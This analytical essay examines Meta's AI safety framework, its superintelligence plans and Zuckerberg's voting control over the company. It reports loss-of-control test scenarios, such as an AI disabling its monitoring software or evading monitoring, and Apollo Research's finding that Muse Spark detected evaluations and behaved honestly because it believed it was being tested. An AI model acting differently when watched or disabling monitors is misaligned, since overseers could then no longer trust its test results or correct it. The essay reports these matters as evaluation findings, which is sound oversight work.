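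In a post that September, Zuckerberg (2026) repeated the commercial argument that companies have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models because customers will reject agents that don't do what they ask. Meta made nearly the same argument about harmful posts, saying it had every reason to remove them because users disliked them.

If one company trains and updates everyone's agents, having access to an agent doesn't give people control of it. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open AI but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI designed by Meta. Zuckerberg's partial answer is a private mode that would stop even Meta from seeing a user's information. This would limit surveillance, but Meta would still decide how the agent behaved. The Week's *Meta* (2026) quoted Will Oremus of The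 Atlantic, who found it odd that a man who "single-handedly commands a $1.5 trillion tech giant" should present himself as a critic of corporate power.

Zuckerberg also proposed that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of their models, so that officials could repair weaknesses in critical systems before release. Two months earlier, Meta was the only major American developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cited the New York Times. The programme was voluntary (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*), so Meta broke no rule. Zuckerberg's proposal would give officials earlier access than a review of finished models would, but he opposes a fixed timetable and warns that delaying American releases "even by a month" could help China.

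### Wang's warning

Wang's tone was very different on 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof, made with its model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X. He said that models would clearly become able to automate all AI research, and that it was hard to imagine humanity controlling either "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build ever better successors, or an AI 1,000 times smarter than people (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

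The two men agree that unlimited self-improvement is dangerous. But Zuckerberg had complained in August that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom", and his plan assumes that people can direct superintelligent agents. Wang's second remark casts doubt on that assumption, because even if everyone had an agent, people might be unable to control one 1,000 times smarter than they are.

When critics asked why Meta was building something its own AI chief feared, Wang replied that the outcome was not inevitable. He cited Meta's growing investment in safety, Zuckerberg's call to limit the computing power spent on self-improvement, and the company's decision to delay Muse. Zuckerberg says the delay lasted several months and was for safety and security. If so, it is good evidence that Meta will give up some commercial advantage, since he thinks even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable".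 But only the two executives have given this explanation, and companies also delay products that don't work well enough. Meta also hasn't published how much of its computing power goes to self-improvement, so outsiders can't check that commitment either.

### How the safety framework works

Meta's frontier safety framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, sets rules for testing the company's most capable models and for limiting or halting them if the risks are too high. The first version dates from February 2025 and the second from 7 April 2026. It covers models that take at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or that are likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than existing models.

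The rules cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and, since the second version, loss of control. For each area, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and "threat scenarios" that could lead to them. In one, a small group without much skill learns to carry out the complex laboratory work behind a known weapon. In another, an AI system disables the software that monitors it.

Meta's framework covers an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond remedy. Meta acknowledges that some serious harms develop gradually and leaves them to other company processes. The framework would therefore exclude nearly everything the whistleblowers described, including teenagers' worsening mental health and the spread of hatred in Myanmar. It would probably also exclude the harm from a personal agent that slowly made its user more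 isolated or dependent.

Meta rates each model before adding safeguards.

| Rating | Meaning since April 2026 | Response in 2025 | Response since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | Could not contribute substantially to any threat scenario | Release | Deploy |
| High | Could contribute substantially to one if deployed | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Critical | Could contribute substantially during further development, or could uniquely enable a scenario in a way Meta cannot mitigate | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

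The new version is stricter about which models count as dangerous. In 2025 a model generally had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, whereas now it need only be a material factor. The required responses have weaker-sounding labels but differ less from the 2025 ones than those labels suggest. Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate, which would mean pausing until then. The table of thresholds is worded more loosely. It allows development if risks are "within acceptable levels", which it does not define, and requires protection against theft of a critical model only as far as is "commercially practicable".

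The tests begin with simple tasks and get harder. In cybersecurity, Meta gives the model self-contained hacking puzzles and ten tries at each. A model that solves fewer than 75 per cent of the puzzles in every category gets the lowest rating. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that cut-off would correspond to about 13 per cent per try, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is roughly 0.75. The cut-off is cautious, since a model that does better counts as high-risk until it has faced harder tests, such as breaking into a company's network without setting off alarms.

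Meta's example for biological weapons is less reassuring. A model that has crossed the high threshold must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use known tricks to get around its safeguards. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60 per cent of the disguised requests. Meta describes the figures as illustrative and says it may raise them, and a release also requires wider evidence that the safeguards work. Still, 40 per cent is a very low bar when an attacker can keep trying.

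To assess the risk of losing control of a model, Meta tests whether it can do software work that would take a professional two hours, deliberately change its performance when it detects a test, or pursue a hidden task alongside the assigned one. It tests more capable models further, including on whether they can do a senior research engineer's work or evade monitoring. Meta's example of acceptable behaviour is a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50 per cent on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents, limits that leave room for a good deal of bad behaviour.

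Wang, the chief AI officer, or the director of alignment and risk, whom Wang supervises, decides whether to release a model. The April framework gives the board general oversight of compliance, but no say over a particular model and no power to approve the safety criteria. In his August essay, Zuckerberg said Meta was changing this so that its independent directors would approve the criteria and review whether each release met them. Zuckerberg also controls the shareholder vote, which could limit the board's independence.

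Meta promises a "preparedness report" with each major release, covering the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. It also promises a description of how each model should behave, and may give authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It can leave out trade secrets but is expected to explain redactions where it safely can. The first report, on Muse Spark, covered all three risk areas. A later report covered a version in which several agents work together, and Meta based it on a "targeted subset" of the original tests.

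### Outside assessments

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, gave Meta a D+ in July. Meta scored 1.32, while Anthropic, the leader, scored 2.66. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, partly because xAI fell.

| Area | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | D− | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C− | B− |
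| Existential safety | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | B+ |

The reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling and noted that it had done more internal and external testing. They criticised its undisclosed thresholds, its board's lack of power over releases, and its weak treatment of chemical and biological risks. The complaint about thresholds is only partly fair. The framework gives several numbers, but Meta is vague about the harder tests that decide a model's final rating.

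They also noted that Meta had not tested for manipulation. This is a serious omission because Meta wants billions of people to confide in its agents, and its own researchers have studied how susceptible teenagers are to novelty and reward. Other companies shared Meta's other faults. The institute listed Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this retreat as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had replaced it.

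An earlier comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found that every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The second version of Meta's framework came out four months later with more numbers, but still uses "acceptable" to describe when the company would have to stop work.

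Outside testing has supported at least one of Meta's safety claims. The security firm Irregular found that Muse Spark could carry out known attack techniques separately but could not yet complete a full attack. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* called this consistent with Meta's own rating.

Meta has also published an unfavourable finding about its Muse Spark model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a version from shortly before launch and found that it recognised when it was being evaluated more often than any other model Apollo had observed. It sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. This weakens confidence in Meta's other safety tests, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in use. Meta still released the model, having concluded that it lacked the autonomy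 and hazardous tendencies needed for the company's loss-of-control scenarios. Publishing the finding contrasts with Meta's handling of virtual reality research, which Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage say the company's lawyers suppressed.

### The chatbot rules on children

In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that gave staff and contractors rules for what Meta's chatbots could say. The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, had earlier received Frances Haugen's documents. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece". They did forbid describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

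Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with company policy. That is hard to accept as a full explanation, because Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. In Meta's favour, the document said that the examples were not necessarily ideal or even preferable answers. The rules also don't show how often children had such conversations.

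In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that its testers had got Meta's chatbots to take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests contrived and said sexual content made up 0.02 per cent of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days. That is one response in 5,000, which could still be many responses across all of Meta's apps. Béjar raised a similar objection to Meta's figures on harmful posts.

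The chatbot rules support the charge that Meta knowingly put children at risk, in the sense that several departments approved them. They don't show that Zuckerberg read them. Meta acted quickly this time, but only after a journalist had found the problem. Two weeks after the Reuters report, it said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have potentially inappropriate romantic conversations with them. It also limited teenagers to a smaller set of AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities.

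### Who decided about AI characters

Court documents from New Mexico's child safety case concern Zuckerberg more directly. They include internal messages from early 2024, which the state made public in January 2026 and Reuters reported on. In one, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that offering adults romantic AI characters that represented minors was neither advisable nor defensible. According to notes of a February meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the company to be less restrictive than staff had proposed and to present the subject as a matter of choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that the team had "pushed hard for parental controls" to switch the characters off, but that managers in the AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

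That message is hearsay about Zuckerberg, like Sattizahn's report that managers attributed the focus on engagement to him. It is better evidence, because the employee wrote it at the time without a lawsuit in mind, and the meeting notes are consistent with it. Haugen and Béjar made the same charge, that leaders heard a specific warning and turned down a workable remedy.

Stone said the state had picked its documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep sexually explicit characters from younger users and to prevent adults from creating under-age characters for romance. The messages support him on both instructions. Zuckerberg apparently accepted some limits and rejected others, so the attorney general's description of a company that refused reasonable safeguards is too sweeping. But Stone's reply doesn't explain the refusal of parental controls, which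 would have let each family choose. That refusal is also hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's later case for putting power in people's hands.

In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, about 19 months after the employee's message. In January 2026 it paused teenagers' access to the characters altogether until a new version was ready. Teenagers could still use the general assistant. The pause restricted a product Meta wanted to grow, though the company announced it less than two weeks before the New Mexico trial began.

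### Llama 4's benchmark results

The dispute over Llama 4 concerns whether Meta was honest about its performance. When Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The version that ranked second was an "experimental" one that Meta had adapted for conversation and that the public could not download. The public version ranked 32nd when the site tested it.

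LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Meta's launch material mentioned the experimental version, so the company did not completely hide the substitution, but many readers would have assumed that the score described the product. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) also found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. This can inflate a score even if nobody cheats. If 27 equally good models each get a slightly random score, the highest will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. LMArena disputed parts of the study.

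Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until the end of 2025, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's test results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. He said Zuckerberg was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun was senior enough to know what happened, but his research group was separate from the team that built Llama 4, and he had left to start a rival company. His claim about different models fits the public record on LMArena. He did not support the more serious rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of generative AI, denied at the time.

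None of the seven earlier whistleblowers made this accusation, though it resembles their charge that Meta misled outsiders. A wrong ranking on a website does little harm, but the same practice would be dangerous in a safety report, where a company could test a well-behaved version and release another. The framework partly guards against this by withholding some tests from the training teams and requiring a new report when Meta changes a model substantially. Models with smaller changes keep their old rating without a new report, so the protection depends a good deal on which changes Meta considers small.

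If Zuckerberg reacted as LeCun says, the episode also counts slightly in his favour, because he held people responsible for a misleading result. However, the poor reception of Llama 4 would have given him enough reason to replace them anyway.

### Automated risk review

In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of the risk reviews it requires before launching new features. Previously, staff reviewers had to approve a change before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team then confirms that it has met them.

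Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new and complex ones. The documents NPR saw suggested that Meta was also considering automating decisions on sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta told employees in its risk organisation that automation was replacing some of their jobs.

Automated review may worsen the imbalance Haugen described between growth and safety teams, because the people who want to launch a product now describe its risks themselves. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation who left Meta in 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not the focus of their job.

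Reasonable arguments support the change. Meta makes a huge number of small updates, and reviewers who spend their days on trivial ones have less time for those that matter. Software also applies the same rule every time. Nobody has publicly traced a particular harm to an automated decision, so criticism of the change remains a warning about risk. Major new models go through the framework's separate process, in which Wang or the director of alignment and risk makes the decision.

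### Accounts by former AI staff

Former employees of Meta's AI teams have mostly criticised the company's management. LeCun told the Financial Times that Wang was inexperienced in research and that more people would leave. According to The Information, Tijmen Blankevoort, who had worked on Llama, wrote in an internal essay in July 2025 that fear of dismissal had damaged the AI organisation. Neither accused Meta of hiding a dangerous test result, and no former member of Meta Superintelligence Labs has publicly done so.

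Their silence is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The group is 18 months old, and Sattizahn worked at Meta for six years before he left and testified. Wynn-Williams's case may also deter researchers who leave from speaking out. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for "other cases of suppressing dissent".

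In the framework, Meta promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation to employees who say in good faith that the company has broken its own safety rules. But every report reaches the internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, so Wang, as chief AI officer, would receive any complaint that he had wrongly approved a model. California's SB 53 gives some safety staff a way to report outside the company, but the framework gives employees no way to take such a complaint directly to Meta's independent directors.

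## Whether anyone can overrule Mark Zuckerberg

An employee's complaint about an unsafe model might reach Meta's independent directors, but they hold their seats because Zuckerberg votes for them. Frances Haugen told the Senate in 2021 that nobody was holding him accountable except himself. Her claim is close to true of Meta's shareholders and directors, but less true of lawsuits, regulators and financial markets, all of which have made him change course at least once.

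### How 13 per cent of the company becomes 61 per cent of the votes

Each Class A share in Meta carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Meta's 2026 proxy statement lists 2,196,045,588 Class A shares and 342,377,716 Class B shares, of which Zuckerberg holds 341,823,978. That gives him about 3.42 billion of 5.62 billion votes, or 60.8 per cent. He also votes 639,347 Class A shares that belong to a research charity he co-founded, which add about a hundredth of a percentage point.

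Zuckerberg holds b / (A + B), or 13.5 per cent, of Meta's equity. If a bad decision cost shareholders $100 billion, he would bear about $13.5 billion of the loss, and the other shareholders, whom he can outvote, would bear the rest.

Zuckerberg could sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, and still win any vote alone. Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them. Someone who owns all the Class B shares, and whose total holding is a fraction s of Meta's shares, has 10s / (1 + 9s) of the votes. This is a majority when s is above 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Zuckerberg has pledged 12 million shares as security for debt, but if the lender seized and sold them all, he would still have 59.9 per cent of the votes.

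The extra votes have no expiry date. All the directors now face election every year. If Class B shares ever fell below half of the total vote, Meta's charter would require only a third of the directors to be elected each year, so a new majority of shareholders would need two annual meetings to replace most of the board.

### What the other shareholders wanted

Meta publishes only combined totals for each vote, so outsiders have to subtract Zuckerberg's votes to estimate how other shareholders voted. Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that a proposal to give every share one vote received 26.5 per cent of the vote in May 2026. If Zuckerberg cast 61 per cent of all votes and opposed the proposal, other shareholders cast the remaining 39 per cent, and about two thirds of their votes were in favour.

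This estimate is too low because it assumes that every other shareholder voted. Many did not, so Zuckerberg's shares made up nearly 69 per cent of the votes for and against. Dividing the 26.5 per cent in favour by the remaining 31 per cent shows that about 85 per cent of the other shareholders' votes were in favour. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter's analysis of the meeting, reached the same figure by subtracting his votes from the total against.

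The method assumes that Zuckerberg voted as the board recommended. On equal voting rights he almost certainly did, because his 3.42 billion votes exceed both the 1.31 billion in favour and the 8 million abstentions. Counting every abstention as opposition would lower the estimate by only half a point, and the other directors and executives together hold fewer than a million votes. Brokers also held 213 million votes that they could not cast because their clients had given no instructions. Even if every outside shareholder who did not vote had opposed the proposal, about 60 per cent of all the votes outside Zuckerberg's control would still have supported it.

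The table applies the same subtraction to both years. The 2025 totals come from Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025). The 2025 estimates subtract all Class B votes, which overstates Zuckerberg's holding very slightly.

| Proposal | Year | Support overall | Estimated support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 2025 | 25.8% | 82% |
| One vote per share | 2026 | 26.5% | 85% |
| Report on harm to children | 2025 | 13.4% | 43% |
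| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 2026 | 3.4% | 11% |
| Report on deepfakes and child exploitation | 2025 | 6.5% | 21% |
| Report on use of data for AI | 2025 | 9.9% | 32% |
| Report on use of data for AI | 2026 | 10.2% | 33% |
| Privacy assessment of AI chatbots | 2026 | 6.6% | 21% |

NorthStar Asset Management (2026), the investment firm behind the equal voting proposal, argued that founder control had enabled a long pattern of governance failures. It also claimed that 88 per cent of outside shareholders had backed the change in 2025, but the published totals support a figure of about 82 per cent, still an overwhelming majority.

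The results on child safety and AI are less helpful to Zuckerberg's critics, because other shareholders would have rejected all six of those proposals without him. In 2024, by contrast, the Illinois state treasurer estimates that between 53 and 59 per cent of outside votes favoured a report on child safety and another on misinformation from generative AI, both of which failed because of Zuckerberg's votes. His figures appear in *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (Frerichs, 2026), a letter urging shareholders to demand separate results for each class. The proposal that got 11 per cent in 2026 concerned executives' pay, so its result doesn't show that investors had stopped caring about children. But support for a child safety report had already slipped below half by 2025, so one vote per share would not reliably make Meta more cautious.

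Zuckerberg's votes had a clearer effect on pay. In 2025 shareholders approved a plan for paying employees in shares, although about 79 per cent of votes other than his were against it. They also voted on how often to hold an advisory vote on executives' pay. About 93 per cent of the other votes favoured every year, but the board wanted every three years, and that option won. When a shareholder asked for annual votes in 2026, the board replied, accurately, that shareholders had approved the three-year schedule, but Zuckerberg had cast most of the votes for it.

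Most shareholder proposals are only requests, so the board could ignore them even if they passed. Removing Class B's extra votes would require the consent of the board and the Class B holders, which in practice means Zuckerberg.

### The directors

In 2026, twelve candidates stood for the twelve seats on Meta's board. Under Meta's rules, the candidates with the most votes win, and withholding a vote has no effect. John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, kept his seat even though he won only 44.6 per cent of votes other than Zuckerberg's, by the newsletter's count. He had attended as few as 70 per cent of meetings the year before.

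Meta's executives serve at the board's discretion, so the directors could dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. He could then use his majority of the shareholder votes to replace them with directors who would reappoint him. The board could therefore remove him for good only if he agreed to go, or if a court or regulator stopped him from using his votes.

Stock exchange rules excuse companies with a controlling shareholder from having a mostly independent board, but Meta has one anyway. It classifies every director except Zuckerberg as independent, and Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, can call meetings and chairs sessions without management. These arrangements let directors object in private. Some may have talked Zuckerberg out of bad ideas, but none is known to have blocked one of his major decisions.

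A director can also count as independent under the exchange's rules despite ties that might make them reluctant to confront Zuckerberg. Peggy Alford, who chairs the only committee that can recommend board candidates, was finance chief of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative from 2017 to 2019. Zuckerberg runs that philanthropic organisation with his wife, Priscilla Chan. In explaining why it considers Alford independent, the board mentioned only that her current employer, eBay, buys advertising from Meta. In 2025 Meta bought WaveForms AI, a company partly owned by the venture capital firm of another director, Marc Andreessen. The board considered the purchase and decided that it did not interfere with his judgement. Glass Lewis (2025), a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended withholding votes from both directors that year, partly because the board had failed to carry out a shareholder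 proposal.

### The share plan that Zuckerberg dropped in 2017

The first successful challenge to Zuckerberg's control was a lawsuit. In April 2016 Facebook announced a plan to give shareholders two new non-voting shares for each share they held. The plan would have let Zuckerberg give away almost all his wealth, as he intended, without giving up his votes. By the arithmetic above, he needs about an eleventh of the voting shares to keep control. Under the plan, only a third of all shares would have had votes, so he could have kept control with about 3 per cent of the equity.

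A committee of three independent directors negotiated the terms with Zuckerberg. According to messages later disclosed in court, Andreessen, one of the three, texted Zuckerberg during the negotiations about which of his arguments were working. The committee approved the plan, and Zuckerberg's votes carried it at the shareholder meeting. Investors sued in Delaware, where Facebook was incorporated. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, days before Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said the share price had risen so much that he could fund his philanthropy and keep control for 20 years or more.

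Facebook spent about $90 million on the dispute with shareholders, including their legal fees. The shareholders stopped Zuckerberg from further separating his control from his ownership, but they did not reduce the control he already had. Meta's planned Class C shares raise the same issue, because the company can issue them without diluting his votes. Shareholders may also find it harder to sue this time, since Delaware narrowed the grounds for challenging deals with controlling shareholders in March 2025. Andreessen is still a director and sits on the committee that weighs Meta's strategy against its risks.

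### The 2019 privacy penalty

The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order, mainly over conduct that the Cambridge Analytica scandal exposed. It was then the largest privacy penalty any company had paid, about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue.

The accompanying order, which lasts 20 years, put some limits on Zuckerberg himself. He must certify to the FTC every quarter that the company has the required privacy programme, and every year that it is complying with the whole order. A false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. Facebook also had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors, chosen by other independent directors. Only a supermajority could remove its members.

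This is the only arrangement that limits his power over part of the board. The committee has since merged with the audit committee, and its duties now include legal and safety compliance for generative AI and for products that young people use. But the order told it to oversee a programme and gave it no veto over what Meta builds.

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. They objected that it left Facebook's business model alone and released its executives from liability for past violations. The share price had risen when newspapers first reported the amount, and investors seemed relieved. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, and Meta called the accusation a political stunt. Attaullah Baig's allegations about WhatsApp concern the same order. Zuckerberg is not known to have faced a penalty over any certification.

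### The Delaware trial of 2025

Shareholders then sued on the company's behalf, seeking about $8 billion from Zuckerberg, Sheryl Sandberg, Andreessen and others to cover the FTC fine and related costs. They alleged that the directors had knowingly let Facebook break the earlier privacy order, and that the company had overpaid the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from being named personally. The defendants denied the allegations.

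The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and ended in a settlement the next day, before Andreessen, Zuckerberg or Sandberg could testify. The court therefore never decided whether Facebook had overpaid to shield Zuckerberg. The settlement amount, $190 million, became public that November. NorthStar described it as the second-largest settlement of its type, but it was about 2.4 per cent of what the shareholders had sought. In both Delaware cases, Zuckerberg backed down shortly before he would have had to testify in open court, which suggests that he or his lawyers considered testimony a serious risk.

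### Regulators, investors and staff

Regulators have come closest to overruling him outright. Britain's competition authority ordered Meta to sell Giphy, a library of animated images that it had bought in 2020 for a reported $400 million, and Meta sold it in 2023 for $53 million. A digital currency project led by Facebook, first called Libra and then Diem, collapsed in January 2022 after American officials made clear that they would not let it proceed. Both cases involved something Meta could not lawfully do without official approval, but the United States has no general requirement that companies get approval before releasing an AI model.

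The FTC sued to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, but a federal judge ruled for Meta in November 2025, finding that it did not have a monopoly. State courts can impose penalties and order changes to Meta's products, as they did in 2026, but usually only years after Meta made the decisions at issue.

Investors can't vote Zuckerberg out, but they can put pressure on him by selling their shares. In October 2022, after Meta's share price had fallen by more than half in a year, the investor Brad Gerstner published an open letter urging him to cut staff and limit spending on virtual reality. Two weeks later Meta dismissed 11,000 people, and in 2023 Zuckerberg declared a "year of efficiency". The shares almost tripled that year. He had been under pressure from many directions and may have planned cuts anyway, but the episode suggests that a low enough share price can change his decisions. Employees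 receive much of their pay in shares, so a long fall in the price also makes it harder to keep them.

Zuckerberg did not accept the part of Gerstner's advice he disliked most, which was to cap virtual reality spending at $5 billion a year. Reality Labs lost more than three times that amount in each of the next three years.

In October 2025, worries about AI spending wiped $214 billion off Meta's value, but this fall had less effect. Meta raised its spending plans for 2026 and easily sold $30 billion of bonds at the time of the fall. Lenders have little reason to set conditions on the strategy of such a profitable company. They would have more influence if Meta came to depend on borrowing to pay for its data centres, but they would use it to protect their money rather than to make its models safe.

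Employees have protested with little success. Hundreds stopped work for a day in June 2020 because Zuckerberg would not remove a post in which Donald Trump wrote that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", but he still left it up. Leading AI researchers have more leverage because rivals will hire them at once, and Meta has lost several. A departure can slow a project, but the people most worried about safety may be the first to leave, and fewer people would then remain to object.

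The Oversight Board can make Meta restore or remove particular posts, but it can only advise on general policy. In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended Meta's outside fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for acting "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

### The case for founder control

Meta's board argues that the share structure lets the company focus on the long term, and Zuckerberg's record gives this some support. In 2006 he turned down Yahoo's offer of about $1 billion, which several people around him wanted to accept. In 2012 he negotiated, largely by himself, a deal to buy Instagram for $1 billion when it had 13 employees and no revenue. Many observers thought he had overpaid. Instagram became one of the most profitable acquisitions in the industry's history, though most of the evidence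 about harm to teenagers also centres on it.

Virtual reality is a counterexample. Reality Labs lost roughly $80 billion between 2020 and 2025 and has yet to produce a business that would justify the losses. Ordinary shareholders would probably have stopped the spending years ago, but they might also have sold the company to Yahoo. One person's successes are poor evidence for founder control, because they leave out the founders who used the same freedom to ruin their companies.

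Meta's board cites unnamed studies showing that unequal voting rights do not hinder performance. But the economists Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that American companies with dual-class shares tend to start out more highly valued than similar companies without them, and to lose that advantage within six to nine years. Meta has been listed for 14 years. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large pension funds and other shareholders, recommends phasing out such shares after seven years.

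Founder control could also make a company safer, because a chief executive who can't be dismissed can spend money on safety even if investors hate it. Zuckerberg told investors in November 2017 that protecting Facebook's community mattered more than maximising profits and that the cost of security would hurt earnings. The following July the shares fell 19 per cent in a day, partly because of rising costs, and his job was never in danger. He could likewise halt a dangerous AI model at great expense. Other shareholders could not make him do so and, judging by their votes on AI, most might not want to.

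This is a good argument for giving control to someone with sound judgement on safety, but the whistleblowers' main complaint is about Zuckerberg's judgement. Haugen testified that staff warned him about the effects of a ranking feature and he declined to remove it across the board. He had the power to remove it and accept a loss of engagement.

Defenders also say that founder control leaves one identifiable person responsible. It does make blame easier to assign, since Zuckerberg can't plausibly claim that shareholders forced him to do anything. But accountability also requires someone who can impose consequences, and Zuckerberg appoints the people who would judge his performance.

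### Who controls the other AI developers

Founder control is common among AI developers, but the details differ. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company would have five classes of common stock, with only one on sale. Its seven founders would hold a single special share through a joint company, giving them 50.1 per cent of the vote, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

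In one respect, this arrangement entrenches Anthropic's founders more than Meta's shares entrench Zuckerberg. He needs about 9 per cent of Meta's equity to keep his voting majority, while Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all of their equity and keep theirs. But the founders' votes cover only general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a separate trust elects most of the directors. The trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, and the founders' control would lapse if fewer than three of them remained in the joint company for 90 days. Although the trust is largely untested and its powers can be amended, Anthropic's chief executive could lose his job without his consent.

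Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors. An earlier board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A legal power to remove a leader may therefore have little effect if employees and investors side with him. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority of the votes, but neither has a majority alone and neither is chief executive.

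The closest parallel to Zuckerberg is Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and, through it, the AI developer xAI. Zuckerberg's position is unusual because he runs Meta, chairs its board and can elect all the directors by himself. It is also unusual because billions of people already use the apps through which he plans to distribute Meta's AI.

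## What the accounts imply for trusting Meta with superintelligence

Nobody inside Meta can overrule Zuckerberg for long, so the company's assurances about AI depend heavily on his honesty and judgement. Critics who cite the whistleblowers usually reason as follows:

1. Meta's leaders concealed harms they knew about.
2. The same person still has the final say.
3. Outsiders depend largely on Meta's own word about the risks of its AI.
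4. Meta's assurances about those risks therefore deserve less trust than they would if its record were clean.

The claim about concealment goes further than the courts have. Two New Mexico juries found that Meta misled the public, though Meta is contesting the verdicts, and the only judicial finding about Zuckerberg's own knowledge concerns privacy settings. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Meta repeatedly gave outsiders an incomplete or misleading picture of problems its staff had documented, and that Zuckerberg had received at least some of the warnings. This is enough for the argument, because someone deciding whether to believe a safety report needs to know how reliable the company's statements are, and it matters less which executive was responsible for the unreliable ones.

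Zuckerberg has the final say because he can replace the directors, but Alexandr Wang or one of his subordinates approves each model. In the essay that Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be "a sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed", and he promised the independent directors power over the safety criteria. Under Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, though, the board judges which directors are independent. The promise still has some value, because US securities rules require a listed company to disclose that a director has resigned over a disagreement about its policies. A director who objected to a release could therefore at least alert the public by resigning.

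Outsiders have some evidence besides Meta's word. Apollo Research and Irregular tested Muse Spark, and Zuckerberg wrote in September that Meta's AI group already used independent evaluators "in several areas", without listing them. But Meta decides what these firms can test. Before the 2026 revision, version 1.1 of Meta's safety framework assigned risk assessment to company leaders and experts from fields that could include legal and policy. Consulting lawyers about risk is normal, but Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage say lawyers at Meta controlled what safety research could find.

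If those three claims broadly hold, they are a reason to trust Meta's assurances less, but how much less depends on whether outsiders can check a given assurance. Outsiders can check Meta's claims about a model they can download, but not how much computing power the company devotes to self-improving AI. Low trust also doesn't mean that Meta's statements are false.

General distrust of Meta is a poor guide to what it would do. The accounts bear very differently on whether it would hide a dangerous test result, accommodate an authoritarian government to gain a market, or help its leader seize power.

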